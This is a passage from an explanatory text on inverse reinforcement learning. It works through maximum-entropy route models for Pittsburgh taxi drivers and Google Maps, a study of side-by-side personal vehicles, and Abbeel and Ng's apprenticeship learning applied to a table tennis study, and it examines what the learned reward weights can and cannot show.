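This is because the drivers' reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the features, so any model that meets the requirement achieves exactly the same reward as the drivers, whatever the weights are.

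Many sets of route probabilities usually match the drivers' average feature counts. If drivers average one left turn per trip, a model could turn left once on every trip, or twice on half the trips and never on the others. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the routes. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the feature counts.

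To find these probabilities, attach a multiplier to each constraint: one weight in w for each feature, and λ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise is

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0. The logarithm of a route's probability is therefore w · f(τ) plus a constant, and

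P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w · f(τ′)) over all routes τ′.

This is softmax choice applied to whole routes, and the multipliers are the reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The derivation shows how a researcher who knows only the average feature counts should assign probabilities to routes. Whether drivers actually choose this way is an empirical question.

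The remaining task is to find the weights that make the drivers' actual routes most probable. The average log-probability of those routes is w · f̃ − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is the model's own average feature counts, so the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the drivers' counts minus the model's. If the drivers turn left less often than the model does, the weight on left turns goes down. When the two sets of counts agree, the gradient is zero and the original requirement holds. On a road map, where a turn always leads to the expected street, this search has no false peaks in which to get stuck.

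### One step by hand

Suppose a driver can take three routes to the airport and has made ten trips.

| Route | Miles | Left turns | Driver's trips | Model, weights at 0 | Model, after one step | Model, final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 24% | 10% |

The driver averages 2.7 miles and 0.9 left turns per trip. With both weights at 0, the model gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3, which averages to 3 miles and 1 left turn. The gradient is (2.7 − 3, 0.9 − 1) = (−0.3, −0.1). Because the weights start at 0 and the step size is 1, these are also the new weights. They give the three routes rewards of −0.8, −0.9 and −1.3. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.449, 0.407 and 0.273, and dividing each by their total, 1.128, gives the probabilities in the second-to-last column.

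The model's average distance is now 2.84 miles, closer to the driver's, but its average number of left turns is 1.04, further from the driver's. The penalty on distance has moved trips to Route A, which is the shortest route but has the most left turns. The next gradient is (−0.14, −0.14), so the second step penalises left turns more than the first one did. After many steps the weights settle at about −1.0 per mile and −0.61 per left turn, and the model reproduces the driver's choices exactly. The ratio of these weights means that this driver dislikes one left turn about as much as 0.61 extra miles.

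### Computing over a whole city

Nobody could list every route across Pittsburgh, but the algorithm does not need the list. It works backwards from the destination and computes for each road segment s a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of getting from there to the destination. Each segment's number depends only on those of its neighbours:

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), summed over the possible turns a,

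where s′ is the segment that turn a leads to. The probability of a turn is its share of this sum. A second pass starts at the origin and follows these probabilities forward to find how often the model expects to use each segment. Multiplying by the segments' features gives the model's feature counts, and so the gradient.

With V(s) = log Z(s), the probability of a turn is exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every V except the one at the origin, which gives the route formula again. Economists know the same calculation as dynamic logit, the model that Rust applied to bus engines, where V(s) is the value the chooser can expect from the best option. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) describe the version for road networks, called recursive logit. They explain that it coincides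 with maximum entropy provided that the driver is certain to reach the destination and no loop is attractive enough to make circling forever worthwhile. They warn that the weights need not mean the same thing in both models, even though the formula is the same. To interpret a ratio of weights as the price a traveller puts on time, for example, an economist also has to assume that nothing left out of the model is correlated with time or cost.

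An alternative model applies softmax choice at every junction to the cost of the best route onward. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with maximum entropy using three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. They regard the uneven split as a defect, because equally good routes should be equally likely. Transport economists worry about the opposite error, which is to count overlapping routes as fully separate. If the two routes that share a turn differ by only a block, a driver may think of them as one route, and then 50% for the separate route is closer to the truth. Tran and colleagues describe several corrections for overlap. We cannot tell from the feature counts alone which treatment is right, because overlap is not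 one of the features.

### When actions have uncertain results

The 2008 method needs a correction when the same action can lead to different states. It maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, which Gleave and Toyer split into two sums, one for the randomness of the agent's choices and one for the randomness of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with unpredictable results, even if the agent has no preference for risk.

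For example, suppose an ordinary road always has a reward of −5, while a bridge has a reward of −3 when it is clear and −7 when it is jammed, with equal chances, so the average rewards are the same. Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random transitions weights each outcome by its probability times exp(reward), which gives the bridge ½e⁻³ + ½e⁻⁷ ≈ 0.025 and the road e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007. It predicts that drivers will take the bridge 79% of the time, as if they could choose to find it clear. If they really take it half the time, the fitted reward has to include a dislike of bridges to match their choices. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards, includes a task called RiskyPath that exposes this kind of mistake.

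Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), supplied the correction. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows at the time. Maximising it subject to the same feature counts leads to softmax choice with

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

The model now averages the values of the outcomes rather than their exponentials. The bridge and the road both have a value of −5, so the model predicts an even split. This version also matches dynamic logit when transitions are random. When transitions are certain, as they nearly are for a driver turning left, the two kinds of entropy agree and the original method is enough.

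### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the records to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the rest to fit the weights and kept 7,403 for testing.

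The model had 22 features. They counted the miles of a route in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many times the driver went straight on or made a left, right, hard left or hard right turn. To save computation, the researchers compared each trip only with other reasonably good routes.

Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end points. One baseline chose the fastest route. Another used maximum margin, which seeks weights that score the drivers' routes clearly above the alternatives. The third was the junction-by-junction softmax model, which the researchers evaluated on both its most probable route and the route with the best total score under its weights.

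| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Junction-by-junction softmax | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| The same weights, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its clearest advantage over the junction model is in the last column, where it gave a typical real route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700. The two softmax models differ little on the other measures, and the fastest route alone covers 72% of the distance that drivers drove. Much of the agreement with real routes therefore comes from taxi drivers' unsurprising preference for fast routes.

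The researchers converted the weights into seconds by setting the weight on interstate driving to match travel at 65 miles per hour. This removes the arbitrary scale of softmax weights and makes each one a trade-off against time, such as the number of seconds a driver would lose to avoid a hard left turn. They also found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. But the weights pool data from 25 drivers, which hides differences between people, as it did in the kidney studies. The features also left out the time of day and the weather. If drivers avoid a road only at rush hour, the model can only represent this as a mild dislike of that type of road at all hours.

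Besides recommending routes, the weights can help predict what drivers will do. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same taxi records to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip. A partly completed trip is evidence for a destination if it would be an efficient way to get there, so a cab heading west is probably not going to the east side of the city.

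### Google Maps: better routes from unreadable weights

Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a road network with about 200 million states in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, all from people using the app's navigation during a two-week period. The largest model had 360 million parameters. The researchers report a 16% to 24% improvement in route quality at a global scale.

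"Route quality" here means agreement with the routes travellers took, and a predicted route counts as correct only if it matches the real one exactly. The baseline added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. Worldwide, it matched 42.8% of car trips and the new model matched 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, and it comes only from a smaller set of test cities because worldwide data on two-wheelers did not exist. Measured by overlap between predicted and real routes, the worldwide gain for cars was much smaller, from 0.69 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures don't measure whether the new routes were faster or more pleasant.

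Barnes and colleagues also compared different kinds of reward in nine test cities, using the same inference method for each. The parameter counts are for the worldwide versions.

| Reward for car trips | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on the same features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
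| A separate number for every road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus the separate numbers | 360 million | 50.3% |

The weighted sum, whose weights one could try to interpret, achieved a little over a third of the total gain over the hand-tuned baseline. Most of the rest came from giving each segment its own number, which has no obvious meaning. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Both numbers correct the map and are not evidence of drivers' preferences. Other numbers may reflect real preferences for which the model has no feature. The paper mentions that travellers consider hills, safety and scenery, but none of these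 is among the road properties it names as inputs. The fitted parameters alone would not distinguish a driver's preference for a scenic road from a mistake in the map.

The numbers fitted to individual road segments cannot transfer to a city with no trips in the training data. Even without those numbers, a reward fitted in one region predicted routes less well in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but it could also be that "main road" means something different in Cairo than in Cologne. Tran and colleagues add that the platform influences which routes people take, so people who follow the app's directions are partly repeating the preferences built into it.

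The Google results are also a poor guide to how drivers choose, because three different accounts of the driver's reasoning predict routes almost equally well. The best method assumed that travellers weigh all possible routes for the next few steps and then count on the best route for the rest. The researchers suggest that people may plan like this, but with the same reward model, the method matched 50.3% of car trips in the test cities, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy and 49.9% for junction-by-junction softmax.

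Two measures of prediction can rank models differently. The model with only separate segment numbers matched more routes than the weighted sum, but it gave the real routes an average log-probability of −26.7, far worse than the weighted sum's −3.9. It was better at picking the most likely route, but its probability estimates for the other routes were much less accurate.

### Two vehicles side by side

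Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, used maximum entropy on a smaller scale, with few enough weights to inspect. They wanted two single-seat electric vehicles to travel side by side so that the passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove such vehicles around an office corridor for 409 minutes in total while talking. The features measured how far the driving departed from preferred values, such as a comfortable distance between the vehicles, a suitable speed or the middle of one's own lane.

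The researchers sampled 900 moments from the recordings. For each, the planning software generated a set of possible movements over the next three seconds, and the researchers treated the movement closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. They took a quarter of the moments from slow driving, because a fit based only on cruising would not penalize standing still. They then fitted softmax weights to these choices.

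The average log-likelihood per choice was −3.346 for the fitted weights, −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for chance. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 1 in 28, 1 in 44 and 1 in 118 for the driver's actual choice. Equal weights therefore account for about 70% of the improvement over chance, which is consistent with Dawes's finding that choosing the right variables matters more than weighting them. Some of the remaining 30% may reflect the overall size of the weights rather than their proportions. Under softmax choice, the overall size measures how consistent the drivers were.

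To test whether the preferences carry over to other people, the researchers refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers. The log-likelihood on the omitted pair averaged −3.360, almost as good as on the full data. The driver's actual choice ranked at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance.

Despite these results, Morales and Ferreri changed several of the weights before using them. They explain that a fit to single moments cannot detect effects that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. In the route formula, the probability of a turn depends on its immediate reward and on V(s′), the value of everything that follows. The fit to three-second movements has no term for what follows, so it gives too small a penalty to a movement that is harmless for three seconds but causes problems later. The held-out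 test could not reveal this because it also scored three-second choices.

The features also caused problems. The drivers alternated every few seconds between a close, staggered formation, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and a wide one, about 1.41 metres apart. The reward allowed only one preferred distance, so no choice of weights could reproduce both formations, and in simulation the vehicles settled between them, at about 1.16 metres. The recorded speeds also clustered at 1.24 metres per second, which was the vehicles' speed limit and not a preference. Fitting the preferred speed to the recordings gave only 1.09, so the researchers replaced it with the limit.

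### What agreement on held-out choices can test

The three studies held out different kinds of data for testing. The taxi researchers held out trips, but the same 25 drivers and the same streets appeared in both sets. Google held out dates within the same fortnight, so the training data already included traffic on most of the test roads. Morales and Ferreri held out people, which is a harder test, but the new people drove in the same corridor. Tran and colleagues say random splits of trips are often inadequate because of this kind of overlap. They cite Zhao and Liang's study of Shanghai taxis, which predicted routes to destinations excluded from training, but add that this does not show whether the reward would hold in another city or under another transport policy.

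The percentages are also hard to judge on their own, because inconsistent choices limit any model's score, as they did with the kidney dilemmas. For the airport driver, who takes Route B on half the trips, the limit is 50%. Comparing models shows which one predicts better, but not whether Google's 49.6% is close to the best possible score or far below it.

Omitting a feature distorts the weights more than the predictions. Suppose the researcher in the airport example overlooked left turns and fitted only a weight on miles. The weight would be −0.47 instead of −1.0, so the driver would seem to care only half as much about distance. This is because the driver often accepts an extra mile to avoid turning left, which looks like indifference to distance when the model includes only miles. The model now predicts Route A, which is right 40% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher who doesn't know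 about left turns wouldn't know that 50% was possible, and collecting more trips would make the estimated weight more precise without correcting it.

Attributing the wrong preference to drivers does not always make a model's predictions less accurate. If drivers dislike traffic lights, and interstates are the only roads in a city without them, a weight on interstates will predict their routes perfectly. The error appears only when the city replaces the lights on an ordinary road with roundabouts, and drivers start using a road that the model still predicts they will avoid. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a model before a toll, a closure or a new service and predicting what travellers do afterwards without refitting, as McFadden did for BART. Their review of inverse reinforcement learning and related methods in transport found little evidence from such tests.

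## Table tennis players: matching feature counts and telling experts from novices

The taxi model needed a map of where every turn leads to compute routes. Table tennis has no such map because what happens after a stroke depends on the opponent. In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Muelling, Boularias and colleagues still inferred a reward function from recorded games and tested whether it could distinguish a strong player from weaker ones. They built on the method in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Like maximum-entropy inference, this method matches the expert's feature counts, but its purpose is to perform as well as the expert, whether or not the weights are right.

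### Performing as well as the expert without knowing the weights

In the taxi model, matching the drivers' feature counts exactly guaranteed the same reward, whatever the weights. If a policy's feature counts μ match the expert's counts μE only approximately, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference in reward:

|w · μE − w · μ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μE − μ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Suppose the true weights have a length of at most 1, which only fixes their scale. Then a policy whose feature counts are within a distance ε of the expert's earns within ε of what the expert earns. This holds for all such weights at once, so it doesn't matter which ones the expert has.

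The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, finds such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and call its feature counts μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μE − μ̄, the gap between the expert's counts and the current ones. If the length of this gap is ε or less, stop.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · f, and compute its feature counts μ.
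4. Draw a line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on it that is closest to μE (the projection), and return to step 2.

The point μ̄ represents a mixture of the policies found so far. To follow the mixture, the program picks one of these policies at random at the start of each trajectory and keeps to it until the end.

For example, suppose a table tennis player can choose between three styles, and the features are the numbers of wide and fast balls in a rally. The safe style has feature counts of (0, 0), the wide style (4, 0) and the fast style (0, 4). The expert values wide and fast balls equally, so the last two styles are equally good, and the expert happens to play wide in three rallies out of four. This gives μE = (3, 1). Starting from the safe style, the method proceeds as follows:

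| Round | Weights (wide, fast) | Distance from the expert | Best style for these weights | New μ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3.16 | Wide | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | Fast | (2.52, 0.64) |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.60 | Wide | (2.79, 0.52) |
| 4 | (0.21, 0.48) | 0.52 | Fast | (2.64, 0.71) |

The distance shrinks in every round, but the weights do not settle on the expert's equal weights. The weight on wide balls is first three times the weight on fast balls, then zero, and by the fourth round less than half the weight on fast balls. The weights vary because they describe the remaining gap, and they would all be zero if the match were perfect. A perfect match is easy to achieve here by playing wide in three-quarters of rallies and fast in the rest. That mixture performs as well as the expert but gives no information about the expert's weights.

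Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. The post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy directly to match the expert's feature counts, without separately searching for a reward. The method also learns the features. Given one demonstration of each of ten simulated control tasks, it scored 16% higher on average than competing methods.

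Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that an algorithm can imitate an expert well while learning weights that are far from the expert's intentions. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style recognisably. In the "nice" style, the driver's first priority was to avoid collisions, followed by a preference for the right lane over the middle and the middle over the left. The learned policy spent 60% of the time in the right lane, as the driver had. The weights on collisions and the right lane had the expected signs, but those on the middle and left lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077, so they barely reflected the driver's preference for the middle lane over the left. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned weights were −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, although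 the style as described favours neither.

The method is guaranteed to match the expert, mistakes included, but not to do better. If the features can't fully express the true reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount they leave out. The expert's feature counts also have to be estimated from demonstrations. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. Abbeel and Ng's formula then requires about 12,000 demonstrations to come within 1 of the expert's total with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer demonstrations were enough in their experiments.

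### Several teachers who roughly agree

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) extend the guarantee to groups. They assume that each teacher's weights are a shared set of weights plus random deviations, and that each teacher acts perfectly according to their own weights. The goal is to perform well according to the shared weights. In the kidney studies, this would correspond to one common preference with individual variation rather than two opposed camps.

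They prove that a policy which matches the teachers' average feature counts does about as well as picking a teacher at random for each trajectory and copying that teacher. Both Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum entropy have this property. The possible loss grows with the size of the teachers' deviations and with the number of features. Adding teachers makes the average more precise but does not remove the loss, because the average still includes everyone's mistakes.

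In the worst case, no method can recover the shared weights, even from this much data. Noothigattu and colleagues found this after trying at length to prove the opposite. Suppose teachers choose between a compromise with features (1, 1) and two specialists with features (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2). If the shared weights are (1, 1), the compromise is best, with a value of 2 against 1.5. But a teacher whose own weights are (1.8, 0.6) values the compromise at 2.4 and the first specialist at 3.3. If teachers' weights deviate enough from the shared ones, most teachers favour one specialist or the other, and the best option becomes the least popular. By adding two more features, the researchers constructed a case in which two different sets of shared weights, with different best options, lead to exactly the same distribution of choices, so even data from infinitely many teachers could not reveal which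 set is the true one.

Results are better when the distribution of choices does determine the best option. In simulations with 500 teachers and choices like the one above, the researchers looked for the shared weights that would produce the observed frequencies of all three options. This recovered the compromise reliably even in many cases where choosing the most popular option almost always failed. However, the method works only for single decisions and assumes that the teachers' deviations are normally distributed.

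### One expert and six contrasts

The table tennis study had only one expert to learn from. Eight right-handed people took part. Five rarely played, while the other three had spent at least eight years in a club and trained at least twice a week. One of the club players was the opponent for the other seven, who each played him under three conditions. In the first, the two cooperated for ten minutes to keep rallies going as long as possible. In the second, the participant competed while the opponent returned the ball "nicely". In the third, both competed. Only one participant, a club player, beat the opponent when both competed, winning 41 of 75 rallies. Muelling and colleagues used the winner's rallies from that game as the expert data, and named the others Naive 1 to Naive 5 and Skilled 1.

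A motion-capture system recorded the ball and both players' upper bodies. In the model, a state describes the positions of the players and the incoming ball, and an action is the place, speed and angles at which the return bounces on the opponent's side. The 20 features include:

- closeness to each of nine areas of the table, and to its edges
- the horizontal and vertical angles of the bounce
- the ball's speed, and whether the stroke was a smash
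- the distance between the bounce and the opponent's racket hand, measured along and across the table
- whether the ball went towards the opponent's elbow or against the direction in which he was moving
- whether the player won or lost the rally.

Step 3 of Abbeel and Ng's method computes the best policy for a given reward, which in table tennis would require a model of how the opponent responds. Muelling and colleagues avoided this by using the weaker players' behavior as the alternatives to the expert's policy. They then inferred weights in three ways.

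The game-value method compares the expert's average feature counts per rally with those of each other player and finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead. Rawat and Rust relay a criticism that such maximum-margin methods treat the expert as a clear winner who must beat every alternative. That description only loosely fits an expert who won 55% of his rallies.

The state-value method is also a maximum-margin method, but it compares similar situations. For each stroke by the expert, it finds the most similar situations in the other players' rallies and compares the features of the next few strokes. If D is the total difference in features, the method maximises w · D − λ‖w‖², where λ controls a penalty on large weights. The solution is w = D / (2λ), so each feature's weight is proportional to the total difference in that feature between the expert's strokes and other players' strokes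 in similar situations.

The relative-entropy method is maximum-entropy inference with the other players' recorded rallies in place of all possible routes.

Since all three methods learn by contrasting the expert with other players, their weights show what sets him apart, which may differ from what he values. If everyone cares equally about hitting the ball deep, the expert's strokes will be no deeper than other players', and the weight on depth will be close to zero.

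### Did the learned reward track skill?

To test the weights, the researchers fitted them seven times. Each time they left out one of the six losing players, or the expert's cooperative game, along with 20 of the expert's competitive rallies. They calculated how much more reward per stroke the expert's omitted competitive rallies earned than the other omitted rallies. They ignored the feature for winning and losing because it would have made the comparison too easy. A larger number in the table means the play was less like the expert's.

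| Player | Points in the competitive game (opponent: 33) | Game-value method | State-value method | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 4 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Naive 3 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Naive 1 | 13 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Naive 5 | 17 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Naive 2 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Skilled 1 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Expert, cooperating | – | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

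Every number is positive, so all three rewards ranked the expert's competitive play first. Players who won more points also tended to be closer to him. The correlation between points and distance from the expert is −0.84 for the game-value method, −0.83 for relative entropy and −0.64 for the state-value method. With only six players, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so the state-value result could easily be chance.

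The clearest exception is Naive 2, who won fewer points than Skilled 1 but was closer to the expert, almost level with him. The methods also disagreed about who was worst. The game-value and relative-entropy methods put Naive 4 last, which matches the scores. The state-value method put Naive 3 last, and so did the opponent when the researchers asked him.

The scores don't measure skill alone, so it is hard to tell which ranking is right. Four of the five novices won more points when the opponent was competing than when he was returning the ball nicely, and Naive 5 went from 2 points to 17. Muelling and colleagues suggest that the opponent took more risks when he was sure of winning. If so, a novice's score partly reflects how much risk the opponent took.

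The expert's cooperative game is in some ways the most informative row, because his technique and opponent were the same as in the competitive game and only his goal had changed. The two games differed by about half a point per stroke under all three rewards, which suggests that the weights reflect what a player is trying to do as well as how well he does it.

The state-value method gave similar results whether it looked one, two or three strokes ahead. For Naive 2, the gap was 0.04 with one stroke and 0.07 with two or three. The sequential part of the model therefore contributed little to telling the players apart, so success at this task is no evidence that the model captures how players plan.

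### Weights that agreed and weights that changed sign

Winning a rally had the highest weight in all the rewards. Muelling and colleagues discuss the other weights only for the state-value and relative-entropy methods, because the game-value method did worst on individual features. The same features had the largest influence in both methods' rewards. Both rewarded playing diagonally into the opponent's backhand area, landing the ball far to the side of his racket and keeping the ball flat, and penalised playing towards his elbow.

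The state-value method slightly rewarded bounces near the edges of the table, while relative entropy penalised them, quite strongly in the lengthwise direction. The weight on lengthwise distance from the opponent was slightly positive in one method and slightly negative in the other. None of the features whose weights had opposite signs in the two methods differed significantly between the expert and the other players, so the methods disagreed where the data provided little information.

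Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used the same rallies and features. Many of the features also overlap. A diagonal ball to the backhand has a particular angle, lands in a particular area and is often far from the opponent's racket. The state-value method weights each of these features in proportion to its own difference, without correcting for the overlap. If the expert cared only about distance from the racket, the angle and the table area would still get weights. The nine table areas overlap with one another too. If the formula measures distance in metres, a ball that lands in the centre of one area counts almost four-fifths as much towards the area next to it as towards its own. Muelling and colleagues accepted the overlap to examine each feature's influence separately, although overlap makes this harder, as it did with the editor's manuscripts.

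They also tested whether each feature differed between the expert and the others. The preferred table areas, the diagonal angle, the sideways distance from the racket and playing against the opponent's movement were significant at the 5% level under both methods, and the elbow only under relative entropy. Flat play was not significant (p = 0.26 and 0.73), although the paper's conclusion lists it among the three key elements of the expert's strategy. With ten such tests for each method, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and the lowest, for playing against the opponent's movement, only just reaches 0.005.

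A more serious problem is that every test compares the other players with the same expert. (The paper reports four degrees of freedom, but the p-values correspond to five, which means six players.) A significant result shows that these six differ on average from this expert, but not that experts differ from novices, because the sample contains no variation among experts.

### One expert, one opponent and no spin

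The same problem affects the check as a whole, because any habit that the expert has and the others lack will help to separate him from a new novice, whether or not it wins points. A better test would be to find other players who can beat the opponent and see whether the learned reward ranks them highly too. Larger samples are possible in sport. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026), for example, uses recordings of 95 people, from novices to experts, in a racing simulator. With several good players, researchers could also separate what the players share from what is personal to each. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) does this by learning one reward for the task and another for each strategy. In a test with a table tennis robot, the task reward was higher for successful returns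 than for failed ones, whichever strategy the demonstrator had used.

The weights are also ambiguous because there was only one opponent. The expert may have played to the backhand because it is generally a good idea, because this opponent's backhand was weak, or because he likes hitting to that corner. A left-handed opponent would rule out some of these explanations, since the backhand would be on the other side of the table. In the model, the opponent is part of the transition probabilities, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities carries over only to sufficiently similar ones.

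Even data from a second opponent would not show whether the expert values shots to the opponent's backhand for their own sake. A player who cares only about winning will also aim at a weak backhand. The weight would then reflect a belief about what wins points, much as a clinician's weight on a symptom reflects a belief about illness. Muelling and colleagues leave open whether people simply try to win or acquire subgoals along the way. Potential-based shaping explains why behaviour alone may never distinguish the two. If the potential of each state is the player's chance of winning from there, shaping adds a reward for every stroke that improves that chance, yet it leads to the same choices as a reward for winning alone.

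The study also removed much of the difficulty of table tennis by limiting spin. The rackets had surfaces that did not allow it, and the reflective powder on the ball reduced it further. *Using Wearable Inertial Sensors to Estimate Kinematic Parameters and Variability* describes the topspin forehand, which can make the ball rotate up to 140 times a second, as among the most common strokes in the modern game. Ace, a Sony AI robot that won three of its five matches against elite players, scored by varying its spin rather than simply by hitting faster shots, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026).

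Removing spin was sensible, because the researchers could not measure it and an unmeasured influence could have distorted the other weights. But the weights therefore describe a different game from the one the club players had trained for. Muelling and colleagues think the lack of spin may be why Skilled 1 lost. He had played for more years than anyone else and returned the ball well, but he seemed to choose his shots less effectively when he couldn't use spin.

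### Why Naive 2 scored like the expert

Muelling and colleagues offer two explanations for Naive 2's result. He may have chosen his shots as the expert did but executed them badly, hitting many balls into the net or off the table. Or the features may leave out something that distinguishes him from the expert. They lean towards the first, since Naive 2 was among the best of the novices. The test's design also makes it plausible, because nearly all the features describe how the ball bounces on the opponent's side, which a ball in the net never reaches. With winning and losing excluded as well, a player could miss often without losing much reward.

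Some evidence also suggests that a feature is missing. The expert tended to drive the opponent into the backhand corner and then play to the other side. Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also played to the backhand, but less sharply and without then switching sides. No feature records where the previous ball went, so the reward can reflect the switch only indirectly, through the distance from the opponent's racket. In one version of the state-value method, Naive 2's last stroke before the end of a rally earned 0.21 more than the expert's.

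The existing recordings could provide a first test of whether Naive 2's only problem was execution. If it was, he should have lost most of his points through his own errors, and the balls he landed should have troubled the opponent as much as the expert's did. If he lost many rallies after landing shots that looked good, the features omit something relevant.

A more direct test would compare where players aim with where the ball goes. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, asked eight college tennis players to mark their ideal targets on the court, then recorded 567 serves. They kept serves into the net as evidence by treating their landing points as known only to be too short. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target area and first or second serve, the stated target was closer to the lines than the centre of the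 serves was. The centres were also nearer than the stated targets to the best aiming points that the researchers calculated. Asking Naive 2 where he was aiming would therefore help, but he might describe bolder shots than he was really trying to play.

Researchers can also estimate aim and accuracy together without asking the player. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, assume that a player picks a target by softmax choice and then misses it by a random amount. They consider many combinations of decision-making skill and accuracy, and favour those that make the observed shots most probable. This method requires a known reward. With the reward learned from the expert, it might rate Naive 2 as a good decision-maker with poor accuracy simply because that reward lacks the feature on which he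 decides badly.

The most convincing test would have the same body carry out both players' decisions. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, did something similar with a humanoid robot that plays table tennis. They trained it to hit a chosen landing point, then froze those skills and varied only how it chose the point. A strategy learned by self-play won 89% of points against one that always aimed at the centre, 82% against random targets and 73% against one that always aimed away from the opponent, so the choice of target alone made a large difference. If the same robot played once with Naive 2's pattern of targets and once with the expert's, equal results would point to poor execution by Naive 2. A clear win for the expert's pattern would mean that his choices were better in some way that the features do not record. The robot's results suggest that this may involve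 the player's own previous target, which the learned strategy considered along with the opponent's position when it beat the rule of always aiming away from him.

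## Intensive-care clinicians: Bayesian inference from treatment records

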